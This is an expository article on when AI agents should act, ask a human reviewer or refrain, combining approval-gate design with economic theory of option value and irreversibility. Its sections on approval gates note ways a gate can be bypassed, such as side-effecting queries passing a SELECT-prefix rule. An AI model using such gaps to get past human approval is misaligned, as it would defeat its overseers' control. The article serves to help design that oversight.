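# The value of waiting before irreversible actions, and when AI agents need human approval

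## Agent actions, approval and irreversibility

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, changing database records or making payments. It often takes many actions in a row to finish a task that a person has described in ordinary language. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so developers often make the agent stop and wait for a person's approval. Anyone who runs an agent has to decide how often it should stop and for which actions. This is a version of the older problem in economics of when to delay an irreversible decision.

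A chatbot only returns text, which a user can ignore, but an agent's mistakes can affect files, servers and bank accounts. Agents also work with less human oversight, which leaves more room for them to misread what a user intends, as the AI developer Anthropic points out in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026).

### From an instruction to its effect

A tool call is a single request by an agent for software to do something. The agent's language model produces the tool's name and the details of the request, such as which file to open, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, treats tool calls as the building blocks of agent behaviour. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a model can find and use tools on its own, though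 the standard recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

An approval gate is a point at which software stops an agent's action until a person, or a program standing in for one, allows it. The person who approves or rejects the action is the reviewer. *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, gives an example in which a user tells an agent, "Archive old orders, then delete them." The agent has tools for reading data, writing files and running database commands, and its developer requires approval for the last two.

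The model proposes all three calls at once. The read runs immediately, while the other two calls pause and the software saves the agent's state. The reviewer receives one request to write the archive file, with its contents shown, and another to run a command deleting every order from before 2025. The reviewer can approve, reject or edit the file, but can only approve or reject the deletion. If the reviewer approves the deletion, the database runs the command, and the model receives the result, "Deleted 42 rows", and continues the task. If the reviewer rejects it, the command doesn't run, and the model receives an error message with any reason the reviewer gave. LangChain warns developers not to deny an action through the free-text reply that the gate also offers, because the model would receive that reply as a successful result.

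The reviewer in this example sees the command but learns only afterwards how many orders it deletes. In the sample data, the archive holds one order while the deletion removes 42. These are only placeholder values, but a real mismatch like this would be easy to overlook because the reviewer answers the two requests separately.

The gate also depends on a rule for which calls to stop. Another LangChain example lets database commands through if they begin with SELECT, the keyword for reading data. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a paper on classifying agent actions, caution that a command beginning with SELECT can do more than read, because functions inside the query can have effects of their own. Under LangChain's rule, such a command could make a change without giving a person the chance to reject it.

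### What it means to undo an action

The actions at issue are deleting data, altering a production system (one that real users depend on) and moving funds. Vendors give similar examples when they explain what an approval gate is for. TrueFoundry's product documentation, *Human in the Loop*, mentions deploying to production, restarting services and deleting data, and the web infrastructure company Cloudflare lists financial approvals and bulk data operations among common uses.

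An action is reversible if one or more further actions can restore the earlier state. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on recovery paths for agents, traces this definition to classical planning, a branch of AI research that predates language models. An action is irreversible if restoring the earlier state is impossible or takes far more resources than the action itself. Many actions fall between the two. A refund, for example, doesn't undo a purchase completely, but it offsets most of the effect. Such a later action is called a compensation, and an action that allows one is compensable. The idea comes from database research. *POLAR* cites 1987 work by Garcia-Molina and Salem on long-running jobs, in which a failed job triggers actions that offset the steps already taken.

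*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the same distinctions to agents' tool calls. Its examples include a setting that an agent can switch on and off, a ticket it can cancel for a fee, and unique data it deletes without a backup. The table adds simple cases for the remaining combinations.

| Kind of action | Reversible | Compensable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Deleting a private file of which a complete copy exists | Deleting a price list that staff can rebuild in a day | Deleting unique data without a backup |
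| Altering a production system | Switching a setting that the agent can switch back | Releasing a faulty update that double-books customers, who then receive vouchers | Releasing an update that exposes private records to strangers |
| Moving funds | Moving money between two accounts of the same owner | Booking a ticket that the seller will cancel for a fee | Sending an instant payment to a stranger's account |

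Sources disagree about whether some actions are reversible. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Waghmare and Sufi also treat a deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting the message does not remove it from the reader's memory. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface appear irreversible, and the figure would be lower if a correction counted as an adequate remedy. The estimate is also rough because the company used its own model to classify the actions, and that model could not distinguish real operations from tests.

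### Who can undo it, and until when

Whether an action can be undone depends on circumstances that can't be inferred from the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever is to restore it already has the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An administrator who holds the backups may therefore be able to restore a deleted company file when the agent that deleted it can't. Even a successful restoration can do damage, because restoring Monday's copy of a file on Thursday erases whatever a colleague wrote in between. Researchers have therefore proposed graded classes of reversibility instead of a plain yes or no.

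Whether an action can be undone can depend on the command used and the time elapsed, as well as on who has authority. On AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, customers can delete the keys that encrypt their data, which, with a few exceptions, makes the data permanently unreadable. AWS therefore imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default, and an authorised user can cancel the deletion only before the period ends. AWS suggests that customers who are unsure disable the key instead, which they can reverse at any time.

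With payments, the interval can shrink to almost nothing. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines an instant payment as one that arrives within seconds and that the receiver can use almost at once. Visions Federal Credit Union, in *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account*, tells its customers that such payments are final and that it cannot guarantee the recovery of money sent to a wrong account number. The regulation for FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, does allow one pause. Under eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), the receiving bank must pay the recipient immediately after accepting a payment, but it may ask for more time before accepting if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient is not entitled to the money. An agent on the sender's side does not control that pause, but it can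 stop before it sends the payment.

The law can also affect how far an action can be repaired. US federal law protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but people tricked by a fraudster into authorising a payment cannot get a refund, according to *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers*, a report by the regulatory news service Vixio. The two transfers may be technically identical.

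### Reversibility and severity

How hard an action is to undo and how much harm it does are separate matters. An agent that sends 15 dollars to the wrong account by instant payment can't reverse the payment, but the loss is only 15 dollars. An agent that switches off the wrong setting may take an online shop offline for an afternoon. Switching the setting back restores the system exactly as it was, but doesn't recover the lost sales. Waghmare and Sufi don't use reversibility as a measure of severity, because a compensable action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

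Requiring approval for every irreversible action would delay many harmless emails, and limiting approval to those actions would miss reversible ones that do harm before they are repaired, such as causing an outage. A sensible rule has to account for the harm before a repair, the loss that remains after it, and how likely the action is to be wrong, since even a huge, permanent deletion can be exactly what the user wanted.

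### Asking as a form of waiting

When an agent stops to ask before deleting the old orders, they stay in the database, which preserves the choice between keeping and deleting them that a deletion would remove. The delay can also bring information, since the reviewer may know that the accountants need those orders for an audit, or may look at the archive file and find it incomplete. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the part of the gain from waiting that comes from being able to use what is learned in the meantime.

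A waiting period can provide information even if no one asks for it. While an AWS encryption key is awaiting deletion, it stops working, and its owner can set an alarm that goes off if a person or program tries to use it. The alarm shows the owner that something still depends on the key while there is time to cancel the deletion. But thirty days without an alarm doesn't prove that the key is unused. Some keys come in pairs, with a public half that outsiders can download and use to encrypt messages. They can keep doing so without any notice that the key is about to be deleted, and the alarm can't detect it.

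The same is true of a reviewer who approves after a glance: the delay has cost something and taught nobody anything.

One drawback of requiring approval is delay. Cloudflare says the wait is typically minutes when a tool asks the user for input through the agent, and months or years for approvals inside long-running business processes. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* page for LangGraph, its library for running agents, describes pauses of minutes, hours or days, which are possible because the software saves the agent's state. But circumstances can change during the pause, so a command that made sense on Monday may be wrong by the time somebody approves it on Thursday. Waiting can also be dangerous. An agent that finds an intruder using a stolen password gives the intruder more time if it stops to ask whether it may block the account.

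Each approval request also takes the reviewer's attention from other work and from other requests. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people should instead be able to intervene when it matters. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter requirements. Still, its argument is compatible with the recommendation in the Model Context Protocol, since a person can have the power to deny any call without having to approve each one.

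### Where to set the gate

An approval threshold is the level of risk, loss or amount above which an action must pass an approval gate. A company might let an agent pay invoices up to 200 dollars by itself and require a person's approval for anything larger. If the threshold is zero, every payment needs approval, and if it is very high, almost none do.

The right level depends on how good the reviewer is, and reviewers make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of right actions that a reviewer stops. Both terms also apply to a classifier, a program that sorts proposed actions into those to allow and those to stop. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer who stops 7 of the wrong actions and 20 of the 990 right ones has a miss rate of 30% and a false rejection rate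 of about 2%, but 20 of the 27 actions they stopped were right. When wrong actions are rare, even a careful reviewer can stop more right actions than wrong ones. A reviewer who approves everything has a false rejection rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%.

Economic theory offers a way to calculate at what risk, and for which actions, an agent should stop, if the losses, the probabilities and the quality of the reviewer are known. Some of those quantities come from tests of undo mechanisms, experiments and interviews with people who approve agent actions, and measurements of deployed agents. Incident reports describe what happened when agents acted without approval, and the rules of companies, payment systems and governments show the current thresholds.

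## The value of waiting when a decision cannot be reversed

A government that delays building a dam in a wild valley can still build it later, but once it builds the dam, it can't bring the valley back. It also doesn't know how much people will one day value the valley undammed. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that, for choices of this kind, the usual comparison of expected benefits and costs favours building too much, because it leaves out what the government could learn by waiting.

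### A model with two periods

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, present a simple version of the argument. A planner chooses what share of a piece of land to develop in each of two periods. Neither share can be negative, so development can't be undone. The planner knows the benefit of developing in the first period, but the benefit in the second is positive with probability p and negative otherwise. Because benefits are proportional to the area developed, the planner does best to develop all of the land or none of it.

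Suppose one planner expects to know no more in the second period than today, and so plans with averages, while another expects to learn before the second period whether development will do good or harm. Both put the same value on developing all the land today, since neither would have a choice left afterwards. But leaving the land alone today is worth more to the planner who expects to learn, because that planner can wait and develop it only if development will do good.

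The quasi-option value is the difference between the values the two planners place on leaving the land alone. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a shadow tax. The planner who ignores learning would make the right decision if they subtracted it from the value of developing now.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, examined how quasi-option value relates to the value of information in general. Quasi-option value is V̂(0) − V\*(0), where V̂(0) is the expected value of leaving the land alone if the planner will learn more, and V\*(0) is the same value if the planner won't. The difference can't be negative, because the planner can ignore the new information. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, retrace Hanemann's reasoning that a planner who has already developed the land gets the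 same information but can't act on it.

The argument for waiting applies only when an action is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain, and there is some freedom over when to act. Most business investment meets these conditions. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that firms usually can't recover the money they invest, but can often delay investing it.

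For waiting to be useful, new information also has to arrive in the meantime. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, lists the opportunity to learn as a third element alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If nobody will know more next year, waiting until then leaves the decision just as uncertain.

### Deleting a dataset today or tomorrow

Suppose an agent is about to delete an old dataset, which would save $100. There is a 2% chance that someone still needs the data, in which case deleting it would cost the company $4,000. Waiting a day costs $5, and by the end of the day the agent will know for certain whether anyone needs the data. These figures are invented to show where the value of waiting comes from.

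| Choice | Nobody needs the data (98%) | Someone needs the data (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 100 | −3,900 | 20 |
| Keep the data for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a day, learn nothing, then delete | 95 | −3,905 | 15 |
| Wait a day, learn the truth, then decide | 95 | −5 | 93 |

An agent that compares only the first two rows deletes the data, because 20 dollars is more than nothing. Waiting and then deciding is worth 93 dollars, so the value of waiting is 93 − 20 = 73 dollars. The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, 78 dollars. It equals the 2% chance of trouble multiplied by the 3,900 dollars that the agent avoids losing if it learns of the trouble in time. Subtracting the 5-dollar cost of the delay gives the 73-dollar value of waiting.

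Now suppose the company has a working backup, so restoring deleted data that someone needs costs only 50 dollars. Deletion then leaves the company 50 dollars better off even if someone needs the data. The agent would delete the data whatever it learned, so the quasi-option value is zero. Deleting now is worth 99 dollars and deleting tomorrow 94. The chance that someone needs the data is still 2%, and the agent could still find out, but information is valuable only if it can change the decision. The quasi-option value is also zero if the law requires the company to keep the data, because the agent would then keep it whatever it learned.

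Decisions with the same expected loss can differ in how much an agent would gain by learning the truth before acting. In the original example, a 2% chance of losing 4,000 dollars gives an expected loss of 80 dollars. An 80% chance of losing 100 dollars has the same expected loss, and deleting now is again worth 20 dollars. But learning the truth would add nothing, because the saving covers the loss even in the bad case. With a 20% chance of losing 400 dollars, the quasi-option value is 60 dollars, and with a 0.2% chance of losing 40,000, it is almost 80. An agent that considers only the average loss can't tell these cases apart. Fisher and Hanemann warn against the same habit in cost-benefit analysis, where analysts often replace an uncertain quantity with its average.

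Waiting can also lead to more deletions. If there is a 5% chance that someone needs the data, deleting it now has an expected value of −100 dollars, so an agent that must choose today keeps it for good. An agent that can wait a day will find out 95 times in 100 that it can safely delete the data. Waiting then has an expected value of 90 dollars, compared with zero for keeping the data.

Waiting is not always right. If a day's delay cost 90 dollars in the original example, waiting would be worth only 8 dollars, and the agent should delete the data at once even though the quasi-option value is still 78 dollars. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher likewise write that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". The example also favors waiting by assuming that 5 dollars buys a certain answer within a day.

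### The hurdle for an investment

Economists who study business investment reached a similar idea by comparing investments to financial options. A firm that can build a factory but doesn't have to is like the holder of an option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up that right. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) calculated what the right is worth, and Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought the approach to a wide audience.

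In the standard model, a firm can pay a fixed, one-time cost I for a project worth V. V changes randomly over time, and the firm can invest at any point or never. Under textbook cost-benefit analysis, the firm should invest as soon as V exceeds I. Under Dixit and Pindyck's rule, it should wait until V reaches I × b/(b − 1), where b is a number greater than one. The project must be worth twice its cost if b is 2, and 1.25 times its cost if b is 5.

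While the firm waits, the right to invest is worth A × V^b, where V is the value of the project and A is a constant, so a 1% rise in V makes the right worth about b% more. At the hurdle, the firm must be indifferent between holding the right and using it, so A × V^b = V − I. The two values must also rise at the same rate there, so b × A × V^(b−1) = 1, because otherwise the firm could gain by investing slightly earlier or later. Dividing the first condition by the second gives V/b = V − I, and solving for V gives the rule.

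The number b is the solution greater than one to the equation ½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0, where r is the interest rate, δ is the payout rate and σ is the volatility. The payout rate is the yearly income, as a share of the project's value, that the firm forgoes while it waits. Volatility measures how widely V swings in a year. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) uses the same equation, written in terms of the growth rate of the project's income instead of the payout rate, to model companies deciding when to adopt AI.

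With interest and payout rates both at 4%, the middle term drops out. A volatility of 20% makes ½σ² equal to 0.02, so b(b − 1) = 2 and b = 2. A firm facing a cost of 100 dollars should therefore wait until the project is worth 200 dollars. At a project value of 150 dollars, investing would bring a profit of 50 dollars, but the right to invest later is worth 56.25 dollars; the two are equal when the project is worth 200 dollars.

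| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | b | Hurdle as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.39 |

More volatility raises the hurdle, since the firm has more to gain from seeing what happens. A higher payout rate lowers it, because the firm gives up more by waiting. If the payout rate were zero, the firm would give up nothing by waiting, b would fall to one, and the hurdle would be infinite.

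Programming an agent to act only when the benefit is at least twice the expected loss would be a mistake. In the dataset example, a 1% chance that someone needs the data makes the expected loss 40 dollars, so the benefit is 2.5 times as large. The agent would delete the data, even though waiting a day is worth 34 dollars more than deleting now. If instead the chance is 2% and the delay costs 90 dollars, the benefit is 1.25 times the expected loss. The agent would not delete the data, even though deleting at once is the better choice.

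The formula does not work for AI agents. The value of a factory drifts with prices and demand, and the firm never receives a final answer, whereas an agent about to delete a dataset usually faces a fixed fact that it doesn't know, and one reply may settle it. The firm learns by letting time pass, but the agent may have to interrupt somebody. In the model, the firm also has unlimited time to decide, and nobody can estimate the volatility of a single tool call from market prices. As in the model, though, the case for waiting gets stronger when the agent stands to learn more and weaker when delay does more harm.

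### Two meanings of option value

Environmental and investment economists both write about "option value", but they disagreed about whether they meant the same thing. Fisher (1997) compared the two concepts in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and in the version published in 2000 he suggested that they were equivalent. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (working paper 2003, journal article 2005), Mensink and Requate pointed out flaws in his proof.

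Mensink and Requate split Dixit and Pindyck's option value into the quasi-option value and what they call the pure postponement value, which is what the decision-maker gains or loses by acting later without having learned anything. In the dataset example, the quasi-option value is $78 and the pure postponement value is −$5, so Dixit and Pindyck's option value is $73. The pure postponement value would be positive if deleting the data were going to cost much less tomorrow.

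Aslaksen and Synnestvedt found that Fisher was right in some cases. The two option values can be equal if a decision-maker who ignores learning would also wait today. For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that someone needs the data, and waiting is free. An agent that expects to learn nothing would still keep the data, and both option values are 95 dollars.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed how to use either concept in a decision. For quasi-option value, his rule is to act now only if the net present value of acting exceeds the quasi-option value plus the simple option value. The simple option value is the value of being able to act later instead of never, even without new information. In the dataset example, deleting now is worth 20 dollars, which is less than the 93 dollars the agent gets by waiting (78 in quasi-option value and 15 in simple option value).

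One of Traeger's examples shows why both amounts matter. A project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or 0, with equal probability, so starting it now has an expected value of 1. If the firm discounts later gains, counting a dollar next period as 60 cents today, starting next period is worth 0.60 without news, and learning the outcome beforehand adds 0.30. The total, 0.90, is less than 1, so the firm should start now. If it counted next period's dollar as 80 cents, waiting would be worth 1.20 and the firm should wait.

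Agent designers therefore have to be clear about which number they are using. The quasi-option value leaves out what is lost by delaying, so an agent that waits whenever this value is positive will wait too often.

### When better information calls for less flexibility

Arrow and Fisher's result applies to all-or-nothing choices. When a decision-maker can do more or less of something, the prospect of better information can be a reason to keep fewer options open. Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a condition for this. The prospect of better information is a reason to keep more flexibility if an extra unit of it is worth more on average to someone with sharp beliefs than to someone with vague ones, and a reason to keep less if the extra unit is worth less. In some problems neither condition holds, and there is no general answer.

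Suppose a team has two spare disks that it could sell today for 100 dollars each but couldn't replace in time. Tomorrow one of its two servers will fail, either one equally likely, and the failure will cost 1,000 dollars unless a spare disk is already attached to that server. If the team won't know in advance which server will fail, it should keep both disks and attach one to each. If it will receive a reliable warning, it needs only one disk and should sell the other today. Better information therefore leads the team to make an irreversible sale, because it would need the second disk only if it didn't know which server would fail.

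*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later analysis, treats Epstein's condition as sufficient for the usual result and argues that it applies more widely than economists had recognised. The usual result also holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. The dataset meets this condition, because knowing the truth is worth 78 dollars while the data exists and nothing after it is deleted. The disks don't meet it, because a warning is worth 500 dollars to a team with one disk and nothing to a team with two.

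In the same analysis, the usual result fails for people who strongly prefer steady consumption over time. They may save as a buffer against uncertainty, and they need a smaller buffer if they expect to know more soon.

The simple argument for waiting is reliable when an agent must either delete a dataset or keep it. It is less reliable for questions of degree, such as how many old backups to keep or how much money to leave in an account. A company that improves its monitoring may reasonably let its agents delete more.

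### When waiting also closes options

In the examples so far, waiting has cost a few dollars and left every choice open. But an agent that waits for permission to block an intruder may permanently lose data. In such a case both acting and waiting can be irreversible, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to prefer either.

The OECD notes that both the costs of an environmental policy and the benefits at stake can be irreversible. A power station's owner can't recover the money spent on building pollution filters, which is a reason to wait. But the pollution may do permanent damage in the meantime, which is a reason to build the filters now.

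An opportunity can also disappear without any damage. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking to what extent a similar action later could achieve similar benefits with similarly low harms. Waiting to delete an old dataset usually loses almost none of the benefit, but waiting until tomorrow to accept an offer that ends tonight loses all of it.

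Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, built a model around this difference, which they call a maturing Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a standard way to describe a series of choices under uncertainty. At each stage of the maturing version, the decision-maker knows more than before but has fewer actions left. Some actions expire at the end of the stage, while others remain available in the next.

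For the actions that persist, Liu and colleagues compare the expected gain from choosing after the news instead of before it with an upper limit on the loss from delay. If the gain is at least as large as that limit, the decision-maker can safely leave all the persistent actions for later and consider only those about to expire, including the option of moving on to the next stage. If the loss could exceed the gain, some persistent actions may be worth taking early.

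With the original figures, the agent should wait to delete the dataset, since the gain from learning is 78 dollars and the delay costs 5. The same agent might also have an invoice to pay, with a discount that ends tonight. It should decide today whether to pay, but the deadline alone doesn't make paying the right choice.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. In one, a program orders stock from two suppliers. The cheaper supplier stops taking orders before the demand forecast improves, while the more expensive one stays open. The researchers trained one version that could order from either supplier early, and another that had to wait for the new forecast before ordering from the more expensive supplier. The second version scored 132.5 points higher on test problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 56.6 to 213.0.

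They then added a surcharge to late orders from the more expensive supplier to make waiting costly. Once the surcharge passed about 0.54 per unit, the best plan in some situations was to order from that supplier early, which agrees with the theory.

But better-informed choices can explain only part of the improvement in trained programs, because having fewer actions to choose from also made the task easier to learn. At a surcharge of 1 per unit, a program that always deferred such orders beat the unrestricted one by 209.9 points, even though an exact calculation showed that always deferring was slightly worse than the best possible plan. In another simulation, of a company moving cash between accounts, the restriction improved results by 117.7 points for a trained program and by 69.5 points for one that acted at random. Most of the researchers work at Ant International, a payments company.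 In their simulations, the information arrives on schedule, and none of the programs had to ask a person for it.

### When only acting teaches

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the planner gains information even if no one develops the land. Their critic A. Myrick Freeman pointed out in 1984 that a planner can sometimes learn about development only by developing. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development. In their example, a company looking for oil off the coast of California may not know whether a rock formation contains enough to sell until it drills an exploratory well.

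They doubt that the example is typical. Biologists can find out whether wild plants have medical uses, for instance, without clearing the land. Even where learning requires some development, a little may be enough. If one small well reveals everything, the company has a reason to drill that well, but not yet to build a whole oilfield.

In Tewari's model of AI adoption, a company can deploy a system fully now, wait to see how far AI advances, or run a pilot. Full deployment brings income at once, but it has a large cost that the company can't recover, and the installed system benefits from only part of later progress. A pilot costs less and brings no income, but it makes the company better at using AI, and the company can still decide on full deployment after seeing how AI has advanced. A pilot is better than waiting if the company expects the extra skill to add more value to that later decision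 than the pilot costs.

In one of Tewari's illustrative examples, the best choice depends on how much of later progress the installed system captures. If it captures 20%, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098, so the pilot is best. If it captures 80%, full deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice, while the other two values don't change. If average progress stays the same, more uncertainty about it raises the value of waiting and piloting but doesn't affect the value of full deployment.

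These numbers aren't estimates of real returns. In the model, what a company learns from a pilot is also a fixed gain in skill, whereas a real pilot might show that the project is a bad idea. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, and discloses that he may hold investments the paper's themes could affect.

If an irreversible action has a reversible version, an agent can often try that first. For example, it can disable an encryption key before deleting it, or rename a database table for a day before dropping it, which can show that a program still depends on the table. The program may be down for a while, but the trial may reveal a dependency that a person would have forgotten to mention if asked.

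### Does expected-value calculation ignore the value of waiting?

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies the theory to AI systems. The paper is about tasks that people do entirely on computers but that AI can't reliably take over, and Li thinks irreversible consequences are one of the features that set these tasks apart. Li argues that a system which maximises expected value will give too little weight to quasi-option value, because it treats the decision as a one-shot calculation, and so will commit too early and too often. Li sees this as a contradiction in the design of AI systems and proposes that people lead while AI supports them.

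An agent that compares deleting the dataset now with keeping it for good makes the mistake Li describes, which costs 73 dollars on average. But the 93 dollars for waiting is also an expected value. The agent still multiplies outcomes by probabilities, but it includes the option of deciding tomorrow and works out what it would do after each possible answer. Arrow and Fisher's theory is also about maximising expected value, over more than one period. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it.

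As Li's own explanation implies, the bias comes from the one-shot calculation, not from maximising expected value. If an agent can't choose to wait or to ask, giving it that choice and a forecast of what it might learn removes the bias. If it already plans over several periods, adding a separate bonus for keeping options open counts their value twice. In the case where a day's delay costs 90 dollars, the full calculation gives 20 dollars for deleting now and 8 for waiting. If a designer then subtracts a quasi-option value of 78 dollars from the value of deleting now, the result is −58 dollars, and the agent waits when it should delete.

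Li also writes that a decision-maker facing an irreversible choice should set a substantially higher threshold for acting. That is often true, but the backup example shows that it depends on whether the decision-maker can learn something useful by waiting. Li's paper also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that catastrophic outcomes deserve disproportionate weight when consequences are irreversible. That would be a separate reason for caution, because quasi-option value arises even for someone who cares only about the average result. A company that would rather accept a small certain loss than a small chance of ruin has a further reason to hold back, even if it would learn nothing by waiting.

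Another of Li's arguments is harder to answer with a better calculation. Li distinguishes cases in which people lack information from cases in which they disagree about what the information means. A family may know everything the doctors know about a patient and still disagree about which treatment to choose, and more data won't settle that disagreement. Waiting could still help if the family uses the time to reach a decision that the agent can follow. But the agent would need some idea of how likely they are to agree and what the delay would do to the patient.

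Li's case against AI systems is also theoretical. Finding out whether agents in use today behave like one-shot calculators requires observing them, and a language model that proposes a deletion may not have calculated any expected value. The theory can show what an agent loses by not considering waiting, but not how often this happens.

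## Calculating when an agent should act, ask or refrain

An agent that has an action ready can take it, ask a reviewer first, or refrain. The best choice depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, what is at stake, how much the agent would learn by asking, and the drawbacks of asking. Researchers worked out the parts of this calculation separately for pattern classifiers, decisions in general, and software assistants.

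### Origins of the three choices

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow studied machines that sort patterns into classes. A machine that must classify every pattern makes avoidable mistakes, so Chow let it reject some, leaving them unclassified. His rule rejects a pattern if the machine's best guess is not probable enough, and the right cut-off depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. If misreading a postcode costs 50 cents and passing the envelope to a clerk costs 5 cents, the machine should give the clerk any envelope it has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

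Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) examines what information is worth to someone making a decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the principle that information has value only if it can change the decision, as in the dataset example, and shows how easily a designer can misapply this principle. Suppose an agent is about to send a parcel, and there is a 2% chance that a wrong address will cost $1,000, so the expected loss is $20. Checking the address will either lower or raise that figure, but the average over both results is still $20. An agent that scores a check by how much it reduces the expected loss of the planned action will therefore never check anything.

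Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) introduced the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from each email a user opened how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Asking annoys a user who doesn't want an appointment less than opening the calendar does, but it delays a user who does want one. So as the probability that the user wants an appointment rises, the best choice changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting.

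LookOut's mistakes did little harm, and the users it asked knew what they wanted. An agent that deletes data or sends money needs a rule that accounts for large losses and for reviewers who give the wrong answer.

### Deriving the rule

The rule needs six quantities. The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the action is wrong | Varies |
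| B | Gain if the action is right | $100 |
| L | Loss if the action is wrong | Varies |
| c | Cost of asking, including delay | $5 |
| m | Miss rate | 20% |
| f | False rejection rate | 2% |

Refraining has a value of zero, and the other amounts are relative to it. B therefore includes any harm the action would prevent, such as damage by an intruder the agent could block.

Acting is worth (1 − p)B − pL.

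The expected value of asking is (1 − p)(1 − f)B − pmL − c. The reviewer approves the action with probability 1 − f if it is right and m if it is wrong. Asking reduces the value by c in either case.

Subtracting the value of acting from the value of asking gives p(1 − m)L − (1 − p)fB − c. This is the value of waiting for an agent that would otherwise act. It consists of the losses the reviewer prevents, minus the gains the reviewer blocks by mistake, minus the cost of asking. It is positive, and asking is better than acting, if

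p > (c + fB) / ((1 − m)L + fB).

Asking is better than refraining if it is worth more than zero, which means

p < ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − f)B + mL).

The agent should act if p is below the lower threshold, ask if p is between the two thresholds, and refrain if p is above the upper one. If asking is too burdensome or the reviewer too unreliable, the value calculated for the lower threshold exceeds the value for the upper one, and the agent should never ask. It should then act if p is below B/(B + L) and refrain otherwise.

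In the dataset example, waiting revealed the truth for certain, so m and f were both zero. With the error rates in the table, the value of waiting falls from $73 to about $55.

### Three actions at the same risk

The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the loss.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Ask if p exceeds | Refrain if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion restorable from a snapshot | $50 | 17% | 86% |
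| Faulty change to a production system | $5,000 | 0.17% | 8.5% |
| Final payment | $500,000 | 0.002% | 0.09% |

If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong, the agent should make a different choice in each case.

| Action | Value of acting | Value of asking | Value of refraining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | $98.50 | $91.92 | $0 | Act |
| Production change | $49.00 | $82.02 | $0 | Ask |
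| Final payment | −$4,901.00 | −$907.98 | $0 | Refrain |

A rule that sends every action with less than 99% confidence to a reviewer therefore can't be right for all three. It would require review of the deletion far too often and of the production change too rarely.

Companies usually express a payment limit as an amount of money, and the same formula can give that amount. Suppose a wrong payment loses the whole amount and a right one always gains 100 dollars. If the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, it should ask about any payment above roughly 870 dollars. If it gets 0.1% wrong, the limit rises to about 8,750 dollars. A company that sets the limit at 200 dollars is acting as if its agent got about 4% of payments wrong. More generally, Horvitz points out that a designer who sets a threshold directly is implicitly assuming values for the outcomes.

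### Why refrain when a reviewer is available?

It seems odd that an agent should refrain from the final payment rather than ask about it, since the stakes are highest there and asking costs only 5 dollars.

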